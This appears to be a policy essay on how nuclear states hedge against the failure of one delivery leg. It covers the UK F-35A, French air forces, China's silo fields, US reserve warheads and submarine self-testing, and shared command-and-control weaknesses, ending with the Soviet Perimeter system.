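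Chatham House's *The UK purchase of F35As increases reliance on US systems* (2025) notes that Britain has no nuclear weapon of its own that the F-35A could deliver. The aircraft would carry the American B61-12, and the Ministry of Defence's *F-35 Aircraft* (2026) confirms that the United States keeps control and custody of these bombs. Fortune's *The UK is buying F-35 fighter jets capable of carrying nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that British pilots could use them only with the approval of NATO's nuclear planning group, the American president and the British prime minister. By contrast, the prime minister alone can authorise the use of Trident, and the order travels through British equipment with British codes.

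Suppose a rival learned to find Britain's submarines. Britain would most need a hedge if the American president were unwilling to use nuclear weapons on its behalf, but the 12 aircraft would then have no nuclear bombs. If the president were willing, American forces could use the weapons without British pilots, though the 12 aircraft would still add some value because an attacker would have more aircraft and perhaps more bases to destroy.

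The aircraft would also have trouble retaliating after a surprise attack. The B61-12 is a free-fall bomb, so the pilot must fly close to the target. According to the 2013 review, fighters are only as safe as the bases they fly from. Jennings (2026) reports in *Farnborough 2026* that the first aircraft should arrive in the early 2030s.

Ministers bought the F-35A for other reasons. Allison's *UK rejects calls for second British nuclear weapon system* reports that the government described the purchase as a larger contribution to NATO's shared nuclear work, which would complement Trident without replacing it. Supporters also want an option between conventional war and a Trident launch, which an enemy might mistake for the start of an all-out attack. Bowen's *The UK's return to 'the sub-strategic nuclear game'* quotes the head of the Royal Air Force calling the F-35A an "important rung to our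 escalation ladder".

Bowen, a professor at King's College London, wants Britain to go further and build a smaller nuclear weapon under its own control. His main concern is Russia's large advantage in shorter-range nuclear weapons. Peter Watkins, a former senior official at the Ministry of Defence, has also questioned the reliance on one patrolling submarine. UK Defence Journal's *Britain is missing a rung on the nuclear ladder* describes a report in which Watkins and William Freer say the present arrangement was designed for a world that no longer exists. As the article's title suggests, they too are mainly concerned with escalation.

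A British air-launched weapon could serve as a hedge against submarine detection even if the government bought it to respond to a limited Russian strike. The American triad was also built largely for reasons other than hedging. But weapons designed for limited strikes might be too few, or too exposed at their bases, to replace submarines. The government has rejected a second British system, arguing that submarines remain the most effective and proportionate choice.

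A report on the website of Salisbury CND, an anti-nuclear group, suggests that the F-35A is a political hedge, meant to save face if the ageing Trident system suffers a serious failure. British test launches of Trident failed in 2016 and 2024, so there is some reason to worry about such a failure. But saving face would not preserve Britain's ability to retaliate on its own.

### France closes its silos and keeps its aircraft

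France had a small triad until 1996. Its land-based force was 18 single-warhead missiles with a range of about 3,500 kilometres, kept in silos on the Plateau d'Albion in south-eastern France. In February 1996 President Jacques Chirac announced that France would close the site, calling it ageing and no longer necessary after the Cold War. He also scrapped Hadès, a short-range missile carried by trucks. France kept its missile submarines and its aircraft armed with nuclear missiles.

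The 18 silos were a poor hedge against submarine detection. Lieber and Press estimate that a modern warhead has a 90 percent chance of destroying a silo. If an attacker fired two at each silo, 36 in all, and the chances were independent, there would be only about a 17 percent chance that any silo survived. Soviet missiles were probably less accurate when the silos were new, but France was deciding whether to pay for replacements that would have to serve for decades.

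French defenders of the silos also argued that an enemy trying to disarm France would have to make a large nuclear attack on French territory, which would leave the president in no doubt about what was happening or who was responsible. The submarines would then retaliate. The Scowcroft Commission similarly argued that nuclear explosions on American soil would remove any doubt about an attack. French silos used this way would not help if the submarines had failed, because they were meant to justify retaliation by sea rather than replace it.

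France's nuclear-armed aircraft are a better hedge. France has about 50 nuclear missiles for its Rafale fighters, which fly from air bases in France and from the aircraft carrier Charles de Gaulle. If a rival learned to find French submarines, the president could, with some warning, disperse the aircraft or get them into the air. France practises long-distance nuclear raids several times a year, with tankers refuelling the fighters on the way.

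France's air leg would be much less useful if an attack came without warning. An enemy could strike the few bases where the nuclear missiles are kept, and the carrier is sometimes in port. The missile's range is only about 500 kilometres, so surviving pilots would need tankers and would have to fly close to a heavily defended country. After a breakthrough in detecting submarines, France would still have some nuclear forces, whereas Britain would have none of its own. But France's remaining forces might not be enough to deter a rival that planned its attack carefully.

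French presidents have usually explained the two legs by what each can do. Submarines provide a hidden force for retaliation. Aircraft can show resolve during a crisis, because a rival can see crews preparing them and the president can call them back. A defence that stopped one leg's missiles might not stop the other's, since the submarines' ballistic missiles fall from space at very high speed and the Rafale's missile flies through the atmosphere. Supporters of the air leg also mention faults in the submarines and advances in detecting them, but official speeches have placed more emphasis on flexibility and getting through defences.

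In March 2025 President Emmanuel Macron announced that the air base at Luxeuil, in eastern France, would receive a new version of the Rafale fighter and a hypersonic nuclear missile by 2035. A year later, at the Île Longue submarine base, he ordered the first increase in French warheads since 1992, as CSIS's *Macron’s Île-Longue Speech* (2026) reports. France then had fewer than 300 warheads, according to Daily Sabah's *France to boost nuclear arsenal for first time in decades* (2026). To Vima's *Macron orders nuclear warhead increase, launches EU deterrence plan* (2026) reports that France will stop publishing the size of its arsenal, so later counts will be less certain.

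Sorrentino (2026), in *Macron will increase number of nukes*, quotes Macron as saying that he was responsible for ensuring the French deterrent kept its "capacity for destruction" in a dangerous world where nuclear weapons were spreading. His argument does not concern detection. More warheads on the existing submarines would help against missile defences but would be lost with the submarines, whereas more warheads for aircraft would enlarge the force that might survive the loss of the submarines.

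Another part of the speech could do more to help the air leg survive. Macron announced a policy of "forward deterrence", under which France may send nuclear-armed aircraft to allied countries for short periods, according to Newsday (2026). OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026) lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Sweden as possible hosts. The British review of 2013 had noted that, with foreign bases in use, an attacker would have to strike several airfields at once, and perhaps attack another country, before it could be confident of success.

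The advantage lasts only while the aircraft are abroad with their weapons, and bases in Poland or Germany are closer to Russian missiles than bases in France. Macron's stated purpose was to involve European allies in French deterrence, so any protection against a surprise attack on French bases is a useful side effect. The Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* notes that he described the policy as complementary to NATO's.

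Keeping a modest second leg seems to cost much less than rebuilding one. France never gave up its air-launched warhead, and its Rafale aircraft also fly conventional missions. It has to pay for new missiles, warheads and tankers, while Britain would have to recreate a whole line of weapons that it abandoned in 1998. France plans to spend about 13 percent of its military budget for 2024 to 2030 on nuclear forces, a smaller share than Britain's single leg requires, but the two governments count different things, so the comparison does not show that two legs are cheaper than one.

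### China's three legs

For decades China accepted more risk than either European state. It exploded its first nuclear weapon in 1964 and promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so its force had to survive an enemy's attack to be useful. Until the mid-2000s, only about 20 Chinese missiles could reach most of the United States. These were liquid-fuelled DF-5s in silos, and crews needed hours to prepare them. China reportedly built dummy silos, and it dug long tunnels to protect shorter-range missiles.

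An attacker would have needed only 40 warheads to fire two at each DF-5, but Chinese leaders seem to have believed that no American president could be certain of destroying all the missiles. The Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang has described this as relying on the attacker's uncertainty. It is a weaker form of the protection that Wohlstetter wanted, because the United States could reduce its uncertainty by improving its intelligence.

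China began to replace this force in about 2006, when it deployed the DF-31, a solid-fuelled missile on a large truck. It soon added a longer-range version, and later the DF-41. It also built six Type 094 submarines with 12 missiles each, which began patrols in the 2010s. By about 2020 it had given a nuclear role to the H-6N, a bomber that carries a ballistic missile under its body. In September 2025 it displayed land-based, submarine-launched and air-launched nuclear missiles together at a parade in Beijing.

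The largest change became public in 2021, when independent researchers found three new silo fields in satellite photographs of the deserts of northern and western China. The fields have about 320 silos in total. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted at least 600 Chinese warheads in January 2025. In December 2025 the Pentagon reported that the stockpile had stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that it still expected more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. It thought China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. Beijing publishes no count, but it repeated in November 2025 that it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires.

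If a detection breakthrough exposed China's submarines, China would lose up to 72 submarine missiles, depending on how many were at sea, but the rest of its force could still retaliate. Chinese planners have probably never relied on submarines the way Britain does. Western analysts generally consider the Type 094 submarine noisy, and its earlier missile could not reach most of the United States from waters near China. The newer JL-3 missile has a longer range, which lets the submarines stay closer to home, as the Soviet Delta submarines did.

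A method of finding missile trucks would hurt China more. China's new silos hedge against that danger because they do not depend on hiding. They diversify its land-based force, much as the Scowcroft Commission proposed that America do with a small missile. It is unclear whether Chinese leaders built the silos for this reason.

### Why China may have built the silo fields

Many analysts believe that China was responding to American conventional weapons and missile defences, which are more threatening together than separately. Suppose an American attack destroyed 18 of the 20 missiles in China's old force, perhaps partly with accurate conventional weapons, which a president might be readier to use than nuclear ones. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California to defend against long-range missiles, so it could fire many at each of the two that survived.

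Suppose the three fields contain 320 missiles with one warhead each. If the attacker again destroys 90 percent, 32 survive. An American commander who fired four interceptors at each warhead could engage only 11, and at least 21 would get through. The fields are also far inland, which makes them harder to attack with conventional weapons. This explanation accounts well for a larger force, although China has not publicly explained the new silos in detail.

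Another explanation is that the fields are a shell game, in which China moves a smaller number of missiles among identical silos, as the United States once planned to do with the MX. If an American planner had to send two warheads to each of 320 silos, the attack would use 640 warheads, about two-fifths of the 1,550 that the last American-Russian arms treaty allowed each side to deploy. China could make an attack require that many warheads without building 320 missiles.

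The number of loaded silos fits this theory so far, since perhaps 200 were still empty when the Pentagon made its estimate. But those silos may just have been waiting for missiles. The theory also fits less well with fear of missile defences. If only 100 silos held missiles and the attacker destroyed 90 percent of those missiles, ten would survive, and 44 interceptors would be enough to fire four at each. Empty silos make an attacker use more warheads, but they do not add to the warheads China would have left to send through the defences. A Chinese government worried about both an attack on its silos and missile defences would want to fill most of the silos.

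A shell game would also depend on secrecy, as the MX plan did. American satellites could detect crews loading the missiles, and there is no public evidence that China regularly moves missiles between silos.

Some scholars offer a political explanation instead. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment has argued that China's leaders increasingly see a larger arsenal as a way to make the United States respect China's power and accept its rise. Xi Jinping told the Communist Party congress in 2022 that China would build a strong system of strategic deterrence. The 2025 parade fits this explanation, but the silo fields fit it less well, because China built them unannounced and left foreign researchers to find them. Beijing may have expected satellites to see them, but a government that mainly wanted prestige could have drawn attention more easily.

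China may also be preparing for a war over Taiwan. It could want enough weapons left after an attack to deter an American president from using nuclear weapons first, or from entering the war at all. Its DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or nuclear warhead and can reach American bases in the western Pacific but not the American mainland. The missile gives China options for regional nuclear war, and it would not need those options if it wanted only to retaliate against American cities.

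In such a war, the silos may serve to launch missiles on warning, before an attack reaches them. The Pentagon believes that China is developing this ability. Solid-fuelled missiles in silos can launch quickly, and China has put early-warning satellites into orbit. If this is the silos' main purpose, their usefulness depends more on sensors and fast decisions than on how many there are or how well they can withstand a strike.

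The evidence points to more than one motive. Fear of a disarming strike followed by missile defence probably best explains why China moved beyond its force of 20 missiles. It explains less well the speed of the recent growth and the regional weapons, which suggest wider aims. Chinese planners plausibly feared that the United States could find their missile trucks, but a possible breakthrough in detecting submarines seems to have had little influence on their choices.

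## Reserve warheads and the search for one's own weaknesses

Silos, submarines and aircraft can hedge for one another only if a government has already built them. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the United States also keeps about 1,930 warheads in storage, in case its deployed weapons fail or the world becomes more dangerous. The US Navy has spent more than half a century trying to find its own submarines, hoping to discover any weakness before a rival does.

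### Weapons held back in a long war

People use the word "reserve" both for withheld forces, which have to survive during a war, and for reserve warheads, which are useful only if crews can load them before the war starts.

Rozmus recalls in *SSBN Security* that from about 1952 to 1962 the American plan was a single attack with every deployed nuclear weapon, leaving none in reserve. (SSBN is the Navy's abbreviation for a missile submarine, and Rozmus helped found the programme that studies how safe these submarines are from detection.) Every president from Kennedy to Reagan asked for smaller options. In the 1970s planners therefore considered having a submarine fire some of its missiles and keep the rest. The Navy had to study the danger to the remaining missiles, since a launch can reveal where the submarine is.

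By the early 1980s the government wanted forces that could survive repeated attacks, a quality planners called endurance. This is hard for a hidden weapon to achieve. If an enemy has a 2 percent chance each day of finding and sinking a particular submarine, it has about a 55 percent chance of surviving 30 days and a 30 percent chance of surviving 60. Rozmus reports that new assessments in 1985 and 1986 found potentially serious weaknesses, because submarine operations were still planned for one surprise attack followed by one massive reply. The Navy then worked out procedures for a long war.

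### What the stored warheads were meant to replace

The stockpile of reserve warheads goes back to the 1994 posture review. The 2001 review called the potential to load them the "responsive force", according to the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favours loading more warheads. The institute adds that the 2002 Moscow Treaty deliberately left missiles and bombers unlimited so that the United States could respond quickly to bad news. The 2010 review, quoted in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (Knox, 2026), described the reserve as both a "technical hedge" against problems with warheads or delivery systems and insurance against a much worse security environment.

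The Obama administration explained the size of the technical hedge in a 2013 report to Congress on nuclear strategy. The United States would store enough warheads to cover the failure of any one type of warhead or delivery system at a time. Planners preferred to make up for such a failure within the same leg of the nuclear triad, and otherwise to add weapons to another leg.

If engineers found a serious fault in the W78, one of the two warheads for the Minuteman missile, the Air Force could replace some W78s with stored W87s, the other type. If there were too few W87s, or if the fault was in the missile itself, the Navy could load more warheads onto its Trident missiles. These would come from stored Trident warheads, because Minuteman warheads do not fit. The government planned an "interoperable" warhead for both missiles but cancelled it in 2018.

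Reserve warheads are a good answer to a fault like the corroded tape in the first Polaris warheads. The government's own inspectors usually find such faults, and a rival may never hear of them, whereas the rival is the first to know about a detection breakthrough. The 2013 rule also covered only one failure at a time, so it did not ensure enough warheads if two legs failed in the same year.

### How long loading takes

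Knox, who wrote for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that supports arms control, collected estimates for each leg:

| Leg | Warheads deployed | Most it could carry using stored warheads | Time to load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 | 780 | weeks |
| Submarines | 970 | 1,920 | about six months |
| Silo missiles | 400 | 800 | several years |

Bombers are the quickest to load because the Air Force already keeps 300 weapons at their bases. Special vehicles could bring the other 480 by road from an underground complex in Albuquerque. Submarines take longer because loading must fit around their patrols. The silo missiles would take years because the Air Force lacks the workers and facilities to do it faster. The War Zone's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* adds that some Minuteman missiles would first need new equipment to carry more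 than one warhead, and that the time required is unclear.

The reserve works best if the silo missiles fail. The United States would lose 400 deployed warheads, but its submarines, well hidden at sea, could carry 950 more within six months.

If a rival learned to find submarines, the United States would lose 970 deployed warheads and could add 880 to its bombers and silo missiles, which are much easier to attack. In the earlier example, an attacker that fired two warheads at each of 400 silos left about four missiles. If the missiles carried two warheads each on average, the survivors would have eight warheads instead of four. The extra bombs would help only if the bombers took off in time. About half of the reserve, the 950 warheads for submarines, could go only onto boats that the rival could already find.

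Loading more warheads also does not add targets for the attacker, which still has to hit the same 14 submarines, 400 silos and few bomber bases. Reserve warheads make each surviving weapon more destructive but do not make any weapon more likely to survive. They would be of little use after a surprise attack, because the storage sites are few and known.

The submarines' spare capacity will shrink as well. The Navy plans to replace its 14 boats with 12 of the new Columbia class, each with 16 missiles instead of 20. At eight warheads per missile, the new fleet could carry 1,536 warheads, about 400 fewer than the Navy has available for today's boats.

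### After the treaty limits ended

For 15 years the New START treaty limited how much of this reserve the United States could load. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but did not limit warheads in storage. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump at first said this sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired in early February 2026 without an extension. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) quotes Trump as preferring to have experts work on a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty.

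Since then the United States has been free to load as many warheads as it likes, but there is little public evidence of what it has done. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Nuclear Weapons Issues & The Accelerating Arms Race* (2026), a campaign group's digest, cites a press report that a Minuteman carried two warheads in a test on 3 March. That would be consistent with preparations to load more, but Kristensen and colleagues note that the Air Force had occasionally flown such tests, with unarmed warheads, while the treaty was in force. Congress had also authorised the Air Force to make its conventional B-52 bombers, about 30 aircraft, nuclear-capable again within 30 days of the treaty's end. An official had called the work "relatively easy", but in early 2026 the Air Force had not confirmed that it would go ahead.

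In late October, Balzer (2026) still argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to load more warheads, which suggests that it had announced no large increase by then. Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* reports that the Pentagon was reviewing its strategic numbers. Outsiders will find it harder to follow what happens next because the treaty's declarations have ended. Kristensen and Korda (2026) note in *World nuclear forces* that these declarations were a source of official figures on both countries' deployed forces.

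### A programme to find American submarines

Reserve warheads are of little help if nobody notices that they are needed. The US Navy's submarine security programme tries to provide that warning for missile submarines, one leg of the nuclear triad. It began after a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in the late 1960s that the country did not understand the physics well enough to judge how vulnerable these submarines were or to design sensible countermeasures.

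In 1968 John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, proposed a separate budget for studying how American submarines might be detected. The Navy already had detection experts, but they worked on finding Soviet submarines. Foster's reasoning, reproduced in Holmboe and Seymour's *APL's Submarine Security Program*, was that people working on both attack and defence might favour one at the expense of the other, whereas two partly separate groups would compete. The Navy started the programme in 1969 and gave its technical direction to the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) at Johns Hopkins University, where Holmboe and Seymour later worked.

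The laboratory's instructions were to leave "no stone unturned", to pay little attention to cost, and to consider what the laws of physics allow rather than what spies had seen the Soviet Union do. Its staff developed a procedure for each possible means of detection:

1. Judge whether the idea deserves study, given the size of the signature, how submarines operate and how mature the technology is.
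2. List the uncertainties that decide whether it could work.
3. Investigate them through theory, laboratory work and research at sea.
4. Build models, usually test them with full-scale trials, and decide whether the threat is feasible.
5. If it is, develop countermeasures, change the submarines' tactics or gather more intelligence.
6. Return regularly to old ideas, including some that earlier work had set aside.

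The best feature of this method is that it starts from physics. American officials had often judged submarines safe because no rival seemed able to find them, whereas the laboratory could examine a detection technique that no rival had tried. But somebody still has to think of the phenomenon before the procedure can begin. The procedure turns unforeseen threats into known ones one at a time, and there is no way to tell from it how many remain.

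Much of the work took place at sea. In 1974 an aircraft carried instruments to study magnetic fields in the ocean, and in 1976 the Navy fitted a submarine with probes to take measurements in the Sargasso Sea. Chartered supply ships towed sensors that recorded tiny changes in temperature, saltiness and current. Researchers also studied optics and ways of searching from space. Another group analysed "patrol habits" to check that crews followed the rules for staying hidden.

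The Navy has continued the programme since the Cold War. CBRNE Central reproduces an undated Navy call for proposals on detection technologies that might matter within five years, in five to ten years, or in ten to twenty. The U.S. Navy's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) requested about $36 million for the programme's main budget line for 2018, while the second Columbia-class submarine will cost about $9 billion.

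### What it found and what it missed

Most results are secret, but Rozmus describes several weaknesses that researchers identified between the mid-1970s and 1983. Some parts of a submarine produced sound at a few telltale frequencies, and others made brief noises. Crews raised their periscopes and masts in ways that an enemy could exploit, and certain contaminants in the water behind a submarine might reveal its path. In each case, he writes, the Navy introduced equipment or tactics to reduce the danger.

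These examples show that the method can work. The submarines had real weaknesses, and as far as the public record shows, the Navy dealt with them before the Soviet Union could use them. It is less clear how serious the weaknesses were. Rozmus calls them potential vulnerabilities, and he was describing the achievements of a programme he had helped to start.

Rozmus was much harsher about what the programme had missed. John Walker, the Navy watch officer who spied for Moscow, had worked in the centre that directed submarine operations in the Atlantic. Rozmus admitted that he and his colleagues "completely overlooked" what a spy could do with top-secret information about patrols, and blamed a lack of "wisdom, courage or humility". They had carefully studied sound, magnetism and chemistry, but a rival that has read a submarine's patrol orders knows where to look and doesn't need an ocean-wide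 sensor. Rozmus also asked whether growing computer power might let a rival combine enough separate facts to narrow the search. A project in the 1970s had begun to study that question, and he suggested resuming the work.

Another difficulty is that the Navy judges the safety of its own weapons. In 1984 Edward Harper, the programme's technical director, told a Senate committee that satellite radar could not detect American submarines. In *The U.S. Submarine Fleet*, a Heritage Foundation paper, Fossedal (1985) reported that the CIA strongly dissented from the study Harper was summarising. Fossedal complained that even supposedly independent studies often relied on the Navy for their data. He also quoted a physicist who expected submarines to become visible by 1990 or 1995.

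Harper seems to have been right on the public evidence, and the auditors who reviewed the question in the early 1990s agreed with the Navy. But Fossedal's complaint about data is reasonable. Foster had separated the people protecting submarines from the people hunting them, yet both groups worked for a service that wanted Congress to pay for more submarines. An outside team with access to the raw measurements would be a better check.

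### The race between discovery and repair

A hedge that a government has to prepare after a rival's discovery is useful only if it is ready in time. Let *R* be the number of years from the discovery until the rival has a system that works in war, *N* the number of years from the discovery until the defender notices, and *F* the number of years the defender then needs to respond. The response is ready in time if *N* + *F* is less than *R*.

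Suppose the rival needs three years. The defender notices after one year and can load stored warheads onto its other legs in another year, so it finishes with a year to spare. A new class of submarine that takes 15 years would be ready at year 16, leaving the defender exposed for 13 years.

| Response | When the defender notices | When the response is ready | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load stored warheads | Year 1 | Year 2 | None |
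| Load stored warheads | Year 2½ | Year 3½ | Six months |
| Build a new submarine class | Year 1 | Year 16 | 13 years |
| Build a new submarine class | 5 years before the rival | Year 10 | 7 years |
| Build a new submarine class | 12 years before the rival | Year 3 | None |

The last two rows describe what a security programme might achieve. By discovering the weakness first, the defender makes *N* negative. But even a five-year lead would be too short for a response as slow as a new submarine, which would need a lead of 12 years. That may be one reason the Navy asks for ideas that look ten to twenty years ahead.

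Fifteen years is a realistic value for *F*, and the Soviet Union took even longer to make its submarines quiet enough. Workers began building the first Columbia-class submarine in October 2020, after years of design. Kristensen and colleagues report that the Navy may not receive it until March 2029 and that sea trials should then take three years. The first patrol would therefore come more than 11 years after construction began, and the other 11 boats would follow. The Scowcroft Commission's idea of designing a smaller submarine in advance would reduce *F*. If *F* fell from 15 years to eight, a defender that noticed at year one would still be exposed for six years.

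Small repairs can be much faster. If the weakness is the way crews raise their masts, commanders can change the rules almost immediately. A cheap fix like this is worth more than stored warheads because it lets the submarine hide again. Loaded warheads are a stopgap. In the first row of the table, the country would depend on its bombers and silo missiles from year three, when the rival's system begins to work, until it had repaired or replaced the submarines.

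The example optimistically assumes that the defender notices at all. Its one-year loading time also averages very different cases. After a submarine breakthrough, the United States could load its bombers in weeks but would need several years to load its silo missiles. The result also depends heavily on the rival's speed. If the rival needed only one year, its system would be ready on the day the defender noticed, and even the stored warheads would be a year late.

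### The 2023 commission and mobile missiles

In October 2023, a bipartisan congressional commission on America's strategic posture advised the government to prepare for two strong nuclear rivals, Russia and China. It recommended getting ready to load reserve warheads, putting several on each land-based missile, and expanding production of bombers and submarines. It also wanted the government to consider placing some land-based missiles on road vehicles.

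The mobile missiles were the more interesting suggestion for a state worried about unforeseen weaknesses, because a rival that could find submarines would usually need a separate method to find missile trucks. Extra warheads only add firepower to existing legs of the force.

The proposal has made little visible progress. No administration has announced a programme to build a mobile version of Sentinel, the Air Force's next land-based missile, and the 400 to be deployed will go into silos. The Pentagon's estimate of the programme's cost has risen to $141 billion, and the first missiles may not enter service until 2033. The Air Force had planned to refurbish the old silos but now expects to dig new ones. Kristensen and colleagues report that it is considering prefabricated silos, which would presumably be cheaper but less resistant to attack. CSIS's *Trump's New Nuclear Architecture for Modernization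 and Arms Control* describes the 2026 defence strategy as fairly light on nuclear details, though it gives priority to adapting the force.

A mobile missile would also take a long time to field. The Pentagon approved full development of Sentinel in September 2020, and the missile is likely to enter service about 13 years later. If a mobile missile took as long, one ordered in 2026 would be ready in about 2039. It could be a useful hedge against a breakthrough in the 2040s, but a government would have to order it years before the breakthrough.

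### Whether reserves feed an arms race

Knox objects to the reserve mainly because each side can see the other's. She estimates that without treaty limits, the United States and Russia could double their deployed forces within a few years. Russia could add about 1,100 warheads. If one country began loading its reserve warheads, the other would feel pressure to follow, and both might end up less safe at greater expense. She considers silo missiles the worst place for extra warheads. Carrying more would make them more tempting targets, like the ten-warhead MX, and a president would be under more pressure to launch them on warning.

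Supporters of the reserve can reply that it has made reductions easier, because a government is more willing to remove warheads if it can put them back. They also deny that the United States started the competition. When New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio argued that Russia had stopped implementing it in 2023. Russia did stop inspections and data exchanges, but Knox cites the State Department's finding, with "high confidence", that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits on weapons.

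Neither side has to match the other warhead for warhead. War on the Rocks notes that extra Russian warheads do not change the number of Russian launchers the United States would have to target. The same reasoning weakens the case for loading American warheads in reply, since they would add no new targets for Russia.

The objection is much stronger against loading the warheads than against storing them. Knox warns that in an unlimited competition the United States could use up its reserve within a few years. It would then have few spares if a warhead type failed, and could not quickly make more. In 2015 Congress ordered the capacity to produce 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, and officials have acknowledged that they will miss that date. Loading the reserve to answer Russia or China therefore uses up a technical hedge that the country may later need. But even stored warheads can worry a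 rival, which cannot know why the other side is keeping them. The United States and Russia both raised the danger of a sudden "break-out" when they negotiated New START.

Research into one's own weaknesses is cheaper and less conspicuous, but it can also increase competition. Someone who learns how to find an American submarine has probably learned something about finding a Russian one. Holmboe and Seymour list new anti-submarine plans among the possible results of an investigation, and by the 1980s their laboratory was also helping the Navy track foreign submarines.

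## Weaknesses that several forces share

The US Navy's search for weaknesses in its own submarines covers only one leg of the triad, so it could easily miss a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly separate systems fail for the same reason. The earlier calculation put a triad's chance of total failure at only 0.1 percent because it assumed that the legs would fail independently. They might instead fail together because they rely on the same part, such as a radio network, or because they face the same unusually capable attacker.

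### One fault in several systems

Spare parts do not always make a machine safer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety. Redundancy works much better against wear. As *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains, physical parts tend to wear out independently, so a spare will probably still work when the first part fails. A design fault, however, is present in every copy from the start.

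Nuclear forces also share parts. British and American submarines draw their Trident missiles from a common stock in Georgia, so a hidden fault in the missile could disable both fleets. This weakens the insurance Britain gets from its allies, although American bombers and silo missiles and the French force would still work if that happened.

The "interoperable" warhead that the United States cancelled in 2018 would have linked two legs of the American triad in a similar way. Stored warheads of that type could have replaced failed ones on either silo-based or submarine-launched missiles, making the reserve more flexible, but a fault in the new warhead could have weakened both legs at once.

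A government can avoid sharing missiles and warheads between legs if it is willing to pay for separate designs. Command and control is harder to separate because the same leader has to be able to give orders to every leg.

### What each leg needs before it can retaliate

The third of Wohlstetter's six hurdles was receiving a decision to retaliate. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the five functions that American doctrine assigns to nuclear command: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, notes that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for this work. Many other military networks feed information into them.

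For retaliation, the essentials are warning of an attack, a leader with the legal authority to respond, and communications that carry the order to the crews. The legs depend on these to different degrees:

| Leg | Warning | Decision | Communications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silo missiles | Needed if they are to launch before the attack lands | Within minutes in that case | Buried cables, with radio from aircraft as a backup |
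| Bombers | Needed to take off in time | Can wait for hours while the aircraft fly | Radio and satellite messages |
| Submarines at sea | Not needed to survive | Can wait for weeks | Mainly low-frequency radio, which reaches only a short way below the surface |

Losing the warning system would endanger silo missiles and bombers much more than submarines, but losing the decision-maker would affect all three. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. If an attack killed the president, officials would have to find the legal successor, confirm that person's identity and set up a link to the military, even if all the weapons were intact.

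An attacker that relied on cutting communications would still be taking a great risk. If an order were delayed by a few hours, the silo missiles might be destroyed before they could launch, but submarines could listen for an order for weeks, and one message to one boat might be enough for retaliation. The attacker would have to block every channel for as long as any submarine could fire. American eavesdroppers reportedly found a flaw in Soviet communications that threatened every leg of the Soviet force, but even that was useful only until the Soviet Union fixed it.

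AI could create new links between these systems. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems, but he considered its use in neighbouring systems "all but certain". He also warned that an error in one model could spread through connected systems, especially if people do not check its output. If several intelligence agencies used the same model to interpret their data, for example, they might all make the same mistake, and a leader might wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

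### Fifty missiles out of contact

On 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact for most of an hour with a squadron of 50 Minuteman III missiles, about a ninth of the 450 that the United States then deployed. Five underground launch centres control a squadron. Each normally controls ten missiles but can take over all 50, so an attacker would have to destroy all five to cut off ground control of the missiles.

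The centres take turns sending electronic queries to check the missiles' condition. That morning a computer in one centre began sending its queries out of turn, which disrupted communication between the missiles and all five centres. The Air Force later blamed an improperly installed circuit card.

This failure affected only part of one leg, and the crews restored contact the same day. The Air Force maintained that an aircraft could still have sent the missiles a launch order by radio, and no public evidence shows that an attacker was involved. The five centres were supposed to back one another up, and having several was good protection against bombs. But they shared a network, so a single bad part affected them all.

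A deliberate attack on such a network could be more serious than a loose card, because the attacker could choose when to strike and might also try to disable the backup. In January 2013 the Defense Science Board warned that nobody had fully assessed how well the nuclear command system would withstand a large cyberattack.

### Orders that can outlast a government

Britain insures against the loss of its leaders with handwritten "letters of last resort." Soon after taking office, each prime minister writes four identical letters, one to be kept in a safe aboard each missile submarine. The captain may open the letter only if an attack seems to have destroyed the government and killed anyone else with authority to order a launch. The captain reportedly checks, among other things, whether the BBC is still broadcasting. When the prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened.

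The possible instructions reportedly include to retaliate, to hold fire, to place the submarine under an ally's command, and to let the captain decide. James Callaghan, prime minister in the late 1970s, later said he would have wanted to retaliate. Other prime ministers have generally kept their choice secret, so an attacker cannot count on an order to hold fire.

The letter is a good hedge because, unlike the system it replaces, it does not need a radio, a satellite or a living prime minister. But it is useful only because a British crew can fire without a code from shore. American submarines have reportedly needed such a code since 1997, which makes an unauthorised launch less likely but leaves the submarines more dependent on communications. The British arrangement places great trust in the captain, who would have to distinguish the end of the government from a severe communications failure.

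The Soviet Union chose a partly automatic system called Perimeter, which entered service in January 1985. As former Soviet officers have described it, the system worked in this order:

1. In a crisis, the military leadership activated it.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shocks of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If the sensors detected explosions and communication with the leadership had failed, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
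4. The crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads.
5. As the rockets flew over the country, they transmitted launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

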